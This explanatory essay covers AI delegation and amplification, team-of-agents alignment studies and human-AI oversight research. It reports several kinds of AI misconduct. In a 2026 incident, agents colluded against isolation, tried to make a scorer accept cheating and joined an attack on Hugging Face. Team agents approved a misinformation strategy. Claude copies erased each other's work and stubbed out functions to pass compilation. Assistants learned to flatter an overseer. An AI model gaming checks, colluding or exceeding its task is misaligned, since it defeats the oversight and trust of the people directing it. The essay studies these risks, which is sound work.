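Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, raises an objection that applies to much simpler work. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he imagines an agent that has to drive a virtuous person to an important meeting and finds a pigeon in the road. Running the bird over might be acceptable in a city with too many pigeons, but certainly not if it is the last male passenger pigeon. The agent understands driving but doesn't know enough about the situation to judge what matters.

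Armstrong sees two ways to fix this but finds neither satisfactory. If every assistant receives the full context, the overseer loses the benefit of giving each one a small, self-contained task. Each assistant could instead receive instructions that cover every trade-off it might meet, but he thinks that writing those instructions for anything complicated is as hard as building a fully aligned AI.

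He also objects to the phrase "preserving alignment", because an agent may be aligned only in certain tasks and with limited power. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can't affect which messages people send or receive. Let Tₙ be the tasks that assistant Aₙ works on, and Pₙ the policies available to it. Armstrong accepts that developers could probably ensure the following:

If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

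But amplification is meant to give the new assistant harder tasks and more options, so it has to be aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁. An assistant that suggests sensible budgets may behave differently once it can sign contracts for the client.

A commenter replied that Cotra's article, on which Armstrong had mainly based his criticism, doesn't mention corrigibility. A corrigible assistant doesn't need to know everything that people value. The driver could brake, or call someone and ask about the pigeon. This is a good answer when the assistant can tell there is something to ask about, but it's less help to the worker doing the subtraction, who has no reason to think the numbers raise an ethical question.

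Defenders of amplification can also argue that the system's alignment comes from how people organised the work in advance. On this view, the alignment of individual assistants guarantees only that none of them is trying to sabotage the result. The designers supply the rest by thinking carefully about what each assistant should do in each situation. They could even replace the assistants with a table of prepared responses.

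This answers both objections when the designers understand the whole procedure, as they did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. It also means a worker's ignorance may not matter, just as a bank can stop money laundering without explaining every rule to every clerk. But when the system has to discover something its designers don't understand, they can't write instructions for using that discovery well. Yudkowsky's first step then applies to the designers as much as to the assistants.

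Organising the work can also create the pressure that Christiano wants to avoid. Armstrong describes an overseer who asks several copies of an assistant for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Training the next assistant on this process favours whatever wins her approval fastest. He expects the assistants to become extremely good at manipulating her after a few more rounds.

Suppose a tenth of the plans flatter the overseer's existing opinions, and she is twice as likely to accept a flattering plan as an ordinary one. If each new assistant produces plans in the proportions she accepted last time, the odds of a flattering plan double in every round:

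1:9 → 2:9 → 4:9 → 8:9 → 16:9

After four rounds, 64% of plans are flattering. None of the first assistants was trying to manipulate her, and her rule for choosing looked harmless. A careful overseer could avoid this particular problem. Armstrong agrees that people could patch his examples, but he doubts they could be sure they had found every such problem.

### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to work alone

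In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking skills. Each had its own task and was supposed to be isolated from the others, but some found a way to communicate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

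Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. One concluded that it couldn't succeed and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. They wanted a way to make the automated scorer accept cheating, and most of the agents that later joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't included.

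The agents soon developed a division of labour. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also agreed on ways to claim a job, ask others to wait and veto a plan. These rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

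Some agents tried things that would probably make them fail their own tasks to give the group information about the scorer. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little computing budget left.

This is strong evidence against assuming that copies will pursue only the question they receive. Christiano and colleagues expected no office politics among copies that were each trained to solve one problem. But these agents took orders from strangers, argued over shared equipment and made sacrifices for a group that nobody had asked them to join. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances, which might explain their behaviour. The 2018 design doesn't include such training, but commercial models may well have it.

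The incident also shows that the computers themselves have to keep the assistants isolated, because instructions to work alone may not be enough. An overseer who compares the answers of three copies is relying on them not to have discussed the question beforehand. If they have, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

The incident doesn't show that aligned agents become misaligned when they work together, because nobody had established that these agents were aligned. Many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the others. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Amplification also requires a human overseer to divide the work and combine the results, and no human did that here. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board, so the ones that did may have been unusually willing to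 break the rules.

The workers Yudkowsky describes do harm because they can't see what they are contributing to, but METR found that these agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Giving them more context wouldn't have fixed this. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined quickly.

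In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. He investigated the incident with Ajeya Cotra, whose account of amplification introduced the personal assistant, and one other person. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one copy managing many others. The same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR warns that these assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and that the investigators often had to rely on them anyway.

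### The same model, alone and in a team

A better test of Yudkowsky's objection starts with a model that behaves acceptably alone and then puts copies of it in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. In ten of them, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The situations came from real cases in which US regulators acted against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software.

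Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single copy on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for a single agent's. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in an AI judge's scores.

The transcripts suggest two reasons, one of which Armstrong's objection anticipates. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. A single agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered ethics. Second, objections had little effect. Agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues.

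Review by other agents didn't solve the problem. In one run, the team had to build a system that recommends news articles, and one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

The results vary a lot between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks but didn't shrink in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. One scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

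Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked more closely at the software tasks. One was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost $1,445 per patient.

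Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single copy did. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So nobody can predict how a team will behave just from the model's capability or from how a team of the same model behaved on another task.

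Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. They also tried several ways of organising the team, and the table shows how many more sepsis cases each one caught than the basic team, in percentage points across all five models. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after allowing for those three behaviours.

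| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| A team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| A team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| A team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| A team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Accounting for these behaviours removes most of the single agent's advantage. This supports the idea that agents in teams left safety to others, although the explanation worked much less well on the news task. The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Giving everyone the goal in a safety document didn't make them more likely to test the program. Having reviewers check each part didn't reliably help either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

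These results suggest that missing context is only part of the problem, since the basic team did badly even though all the agents knew about both goals. Combining a statement of the goal with an agent assigned to pursue it helped most reliably. In the consultancy tasks, a similar arrangement with an ethics lead also worked best for Opus 4.1.

Other research from 2026 also suggests that a team of aligned assistants may not stay aligned, but it leaves open how much the team's organisation matters. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) had one model delegate hazardous tasks to another, and found with six leading models that safe behaviour by individual models didn't carry over to the pair. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites evidence that groups of models can develop biases that no member shows alone. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that changing the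 order in which agents speak can greatly change the outcome, even when all have instructions to follow the same standards. But Shen and colleagues sampled 90 differently organised consultancies and found that structure made little difference to the gap. They mostly varied the size of the team, its roles and who could email whom, which may matter less than speaking order.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that alignment doesn't compose, but acknowledges that none of the studies it discusses establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Working in a team might bring out a flaw that each copy already had. Shen, Srinivasan and their colleagues chose tasks in which every solution sacrifices something, and they treat a single agent's choice as the standard. That makes sense for measuring the effect of teamwork, but it doesn't prove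 that the single agent's choice was right.

The safety lead result is encouraging for amplification, because it shows that a fairly simple change in organisation can restore much of what a team loses. But one agent could have written the whole sepsis program by itself, so the lead could understand everything the team had made. In Yudkowsky's example, the team has invented something that none of its members can understand, so a safety lead chosen from among them couldn't understand it either.

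## Do people with AI assistants outperform people alone and AI alone?

The teams of models in those experiments worked without a human overseer. Many other experiments have paired a person with an AI. On average, the pair does better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the paper expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

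On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI help was better than about 74% of scores without it. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone, so in the average experiment, someone who cared only about the measured result should have used just the better one.

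| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the last two rows, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

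In two experiments with the same design, people saw predictions from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters because people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems the researchers studied.

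Creative work may suit combinations of people and AI because it mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. The gain on creative tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results, but combinations clearly did better on these tasks than on choosing between options.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only small samples of the agents' work.

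In both analyses, gains over people alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so the true gains may be smaller than 0.64 and 0.53. Publication bias is less likely to explain why combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, since journals would presumably favour successful combinations.

These averages are weak evidence about delegation. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is compatible with a large gain or a sizeable loss. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because those experiments may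 also have differed in other ways.

The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. Amplification would be most valuable for those tasks.

### Keeping the person's answer or the AI's

AI safety researchers have run their own experiments, in which people use AI to help them answer hard questions or find mistakes in a model's work. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that non-experts chatting with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the non-experts or the model alone. The same year, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. Shi and colleagues report that CriticGPT made individual people better at the task, but that the human-AI team did not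 outperform the model alone.

Later experiments also tested a simpler arrangement called hybridisation, in which the person and the AI answer separately and a rule determines whose answer to keep. The rule is usually based on confidence, so the person's answer is used when the AI's confidence is low.

Jain and colleagues made this work for fact-checking. Their AI searched the web to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly.

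The AI's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 of the sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human raters 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest gives an overall accuracy of

87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%.

This beats both people alone and the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing how well it worked on these sentences, which may slightly overstate the gain. Nearby cut-offs also produced a gain.

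The method needs an AI whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, and people who do better than the AI in those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much less room for improvement on a mixture of reading, reasoning, factual and deception-detection questions. Majority votes of human raters were right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

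Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which people would have more to contribute. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including questions about whether a model was lying, whether a robot's plan was unsafe and which of two replies a person preferred. People and AI did about equally well, partly because the researchers left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more.

In total, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements. Shi and colleagues grouped them into committees, usually of three, and counted the most common answer. Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Their mistakes overlapped only partly:

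- The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions.
- Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 15.5%.

Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%). Picking the same way between Gemini and the committees would give 76.6%. Pairing people with a model also offered more than pairing the two models, because Sonnet and Gemini had more mistakes in common.

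The 78.0% shows how much a perfect choice could gain, but it doesn't show that people knew something the AI didn't. If every question had two possible answers, a coin flip would be right on half of Sonnet's mistakes, and a perfect choice between Sonnet's answer and the coin's would score about 83%. Disagreement is useful only if there is a way to tell which answer to trust.

None of the rules that Shi and colleagues tried for using people and a model together was consistently more accurate than the better of the two alone. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting the confidence scores, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others.

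Sonnet's stated confidence was informative, but not enough to reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet would have stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figure for agreement within the human committees was 64%.

Choosing between two finished answers also can't produce a better third one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person and an AI who exchange information may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. In principle, people who work with an AI could beat the 78.0%, as long as its suggestions don't make their judgement worse.

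### How over-reliance works

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping the raters. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Raters couldn't see Sonnet's confidence in the answers. In the second, called iterative subtask delegation, Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the rater.

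| | Suggested answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| People alone, on questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People with help, on questions the AI got wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Effect of help on questions the AI got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

On the overall figures, help seems to make little difference. The subtask method even comes out two points ahead of people alone and about one point ahead of Gemini alone, though still behind Sonnet. But with either kind of help, people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The small overall changes come from adding a gain on the questions the AI got right to a loss on those it got wrong. For the suggested answers, this is

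0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. Accepting a plausible answer without checking it saves effort, and the answer is usually right if the AI is usually right. But a wrong answer with a convincing reason looks much like a right one, so people also accept answers they would have rejected if they had worked on the question alone.

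A simple model shows why this prevents a pair from beating both of its members. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of questions, and the person alone is right on a share h. If the person copies the AI on a random share s of questions and otherwise answers as before, their accuracy becomes

sa + (1 − s)h.

If a person copies an AI's answers indiscriminately, their performance is always between what they would achieve alone (h) and what the AI would achieve alone (a). Indiscriminate copying therefore helps a person who is worse than the AI, but it can never make them better than the AI.

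The raters' results are close to what this model predicts. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, as it would if they copied Sonnet 44% of the time. Copying at that rate would raise their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right by about 10 points, and the actual gain was 7.3. For Gemini's subtasks, the same calculation gives a copying rate of 40% and a predicted gain of 9 points, compared with an actual gain of 11.5. The fit is only rough because the suggestions people saw sometimes differed from the answers the AI models gave in their own tests.

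To beat the AI, people have to correct more of its answers than they spoil by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Without help, the committees would have corrected 12.7% of Sonnet's answers and spoiled 15.5%. With suggestions, they would have spoiled 10.7% but corrected just 7.1%, a drop of more than two-fifths in useful corrections. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the committee or Sonnet had it would score about 72% with suggestions, down from 78.0% without them.

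Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the suggestion Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the lie-detection dataset and 16% in the dataset about preferred replies. They couldn't see which suggestion Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the top-ranked suggestion also came with the most convincing reason.

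The loss matters most where oversight is supposed to prevent harm. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Help improved their accuracy on safe plans, so it made them more willing to approve plans in general.

Shi and colleagues collected the ratings in separate studies and couldn't establish that they had randomly assigned participants to the studies, so the groups being compared may have differed. The assistants also had no web search, while the models answering alone had it on two datasets. This may partly explain why suggested answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points. On questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

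Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right, and on tedious questions they sometimes used a suggestion to avoid reading the material.

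### Evidence without a verdict

The information an assistant shows people can greatly affect how well they perform. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays of their AI fact-checker's work on different groups of raters. The fullest display included its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence. On sentences the AI was unsure about, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong.

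Only one display helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. It showed the search results and quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong, although the second increase could be due to chance. These raters still had to reach their own conclusions, and a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

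Another display presented two opposing cases, like a one-round debate. People did not over-rely on it, but they did no better with it than without help, so they may have ignored it.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes by people who saw only the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is the clearest case here of a combination beating both people alone (80.6%) and the AI alone (87.7%). It is less clear how much of the rise from 89.3% came from the evidence, because some of the raters had more practice from earlier rounds.

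With practice, unassisted individual raters improved from 75.1% accuracy to 82.7% in a later round of the experiment. Hybridisation still beat both people and the AI, at 90.3%, but seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and the fullest display now made them significantly less accurate than having no help. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore make people who have learned the task less accurate.

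Delegation fits quite well with having assistants give evidence without a verdict. In the salt and sugar example, the assistant supplied two quantities and the person drew the conclusion. An overseer who asks for a final recommendation instead gives up some protection against over-relying on the assistant. But even a narrow answer can be wrong, and people may over-rely on it too.

### When the model delegates to the person

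Shi and colleagues' version of subtask delegation reverses the roles in a test of amplification by making the model the overseer. The model states the goal, divides the task, decides which parts need a person and combines the results. The rater fills in the gaps and reviews the final answer.

On questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater none to answer. The raters mostly reviewed its work, so the drop in corrections is not surprising.

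Xu and colleagues used an earlier version of the method, with mixed results. Compared with people working alone, it raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 10 points on factual searches and 18 points on very hard academic questions. But it lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. On the long texts, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so the model must have done nearly all the work behind that gain.

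The method did not improve deception detection, because people could answer every part of a question correctly without considering whether the AI was being deceptive. For example, when the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model split the question into parts about gardening advice. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall objective and explain why each part was relevant.

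A human director would be less likely to lose sight of the purpose, since the purpose is theirs. They could also ask for evidence instead of a verdict, or give the same question to a second copy of the model when an answer looked odd. But a person who doesn't understand the subject may divide the task worse than the model would. The subtask experiments can't show which effect is larger, because nobody in them could choose the questions.

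### What a fair test would need

A fair test of human-directed delegation has to separate what the person contributes from what the extra computation contributes. That takes at least five conditions, all with the same questions and comparable limits on time and computation:

| Condition | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| A person alone | Shows whether the assistants help the person |
| One copy of the model alone | Shows whether the combined system could teach the next model anything |
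| A team of copies directed by another copy | Shows how much of the gain needs no human |
| A person who reviews that team's finished answer | Shows what a human adds by checking |
| A person who directs the team of copies | Shows what a human adds by directing |

If the last condition beats only the first two, delegation works but may not need a human director. It would have to beat the third to show that the human improves the results, and the fourth to show that directing the assistants helps more than checking their work at the end.

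The researchers should assign people to conditions at random and give them equal practice. They would also need enough questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two conditions, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of questions is roughly

n ≈ 8d / δ²,

where δ is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two conditions gets the right answer. If d is 20%, detecting a difference of five points takes about 640 questions, and detecting one point takes about 16,000. The real numbers would be higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. This is why the 0.4-point gain that Xu and colleagues found on 952 questions means so little.

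The choice of task matters just as much. The questions should be too large or too hard for the person alone, but the researchers need reliable answers, hidden from the participants. The model should be confidently wrong on some questions, since a rule that sends the person only the cases where the model is uncertain would hide these. The participants should include experts as well as the online raters who took part in most of the oversight experiments. They should also have time to learn how to direct a team, which is a different skill from answering questions.

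Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge the result, because it can stay the same while people stop catching mistakes. Researchers should report separately how well people do on cases the model alone would get right and on cases it would get wrong, as Shi and colleagues do. They should also report how much human time the system uses.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *READY or Not* that AI agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability. They assessed agents that audit patients' medical records, with a rule that decides which cases go to a human for review. Without review, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues chose the rule on one set of cases and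 tested it on another, to check that it hadn't worked on the first set by luck.

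## What is left for the human when assistants do most of the work?

Christiano and colleagues predicted in 2018 that as the assistant improved, the overseer would mostly coordinate copies of it. The overseer might even delegate the choice of useful subquestions to a very sophisticated assistant. The human still has to take part, because nothing else in the system defines a good answer.

Many software engineers and AI researchers now work roughly this way, though usually to finish a project rather than to train the next model.

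### One engineer and 64 copies

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project of this kind. Sumner himself wrote the first version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Zig. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines, and he wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Over 11 days in May, he used about 50 workflows, each a repeating series of steps carried out by copies of Anthropic's model Claude. At the busiest times, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies in each. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

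Sumner works for Anthropic and used a model it hadn't yet released, so his account isn't independent. But the new version of Bun is in real use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code.

The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read it all. Sumner read a lot of the code but spent most of his effort on other things.

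Sumner first decided to translate everything at once and to make the Rust look as much like the Zig as possible. Then he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies of Claude, and Sumner read it before they started.

A literal translation keeps some code that Rust can't check for memory errors (about 4% of the total when Sumner wrote his account), but engineers who knew the old code can understand the new code. Sumner preferred to keep the code familiar and clean it up later. He made a similar judgement at the end, when he was confident enough to commit to the new version but not yet to release it.

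Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner tried three. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewing copies saw each change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. During the full run, Sumner read some of the output. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the instructions that had caused it so that the other copies would stop making the same mistake.

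Some problems needed a quick response. About two minutes into the full run, copies that shared a folder began running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands before the run continued. Later, he asked the copies to get every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Some did this by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

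Before approving the result, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the old code and the new.

Claude did much of the dividing as well as the translating, as Christiano and colleagues had expected. Sumner's part was to say what he wanted and to notice when the copies had misunderstood him. The placeholders satisfied his request as he had worded it, but he could see that they were wrong because he knew what the functions were for.

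The project also had an external measure of success, which amplification is meant to work without. Bun's tests made over a million checks and worked equally well on either version. The people who wrote them had already decided how Bun should behave in a great many situations, and no comparable tests exist for a transit plan.

Even these tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known mistakes that the new version introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that it removed. One mistake involved a line that checks whether something is true. In Zig, such a line runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users get. This line also added a file to a list, so in the users' version the file was never added. Two AI reviewers are supposed to have looked at every line, but the mistake still got through. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost the same,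 and the developers' version worked.

### How much do the agents lead?

Sumner's project is one unusually well-documented success, but AI companies have also published figures about their work as a whole. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. This means Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they are only a rough guide.

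OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work at the company. People decide what needs doing, and several agents take on limited pieces of it. The ratio measures how much work people hand over, so it doesn't mean an agent can replace three researchers.

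People also step in while the agents work, and both companies publish figures on how often this happens. But *Comprehension Audits* points out that these figures don't measure how much the people understood. Someone might have understood the problem and explained it, or might just have seen an error message and told the agent to try again.

More activity also doesn't guarantee proportionately more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One likely reason is that several steps between writing code and releasing it, including review, still take human time.

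### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that tried to double its engineers' output with AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer gave them a year to do it, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody normally reviews before it is merged into the program. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

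The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase is due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

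Developers made about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months with the tools, and twice as many after nine. Directing agents may be a skill that takes months to learn, but the models also improved during this period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

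| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review of any kind | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention, and they handled the extra work by approving it without comment or leaving it to AI.

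This shows, in a real company, how the effort needed to check work limits delegation. The company got past that limit by having people check less of the work. Late in the study, it also began approving some pull requests automatically.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. But these measures only capture faults that somebody quickly notices and traces back. They would miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that works today but that no one will be able to modify next year.

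The company was also a favourable case. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and it had a lot of new code. In code repositories created since 2022, AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference.

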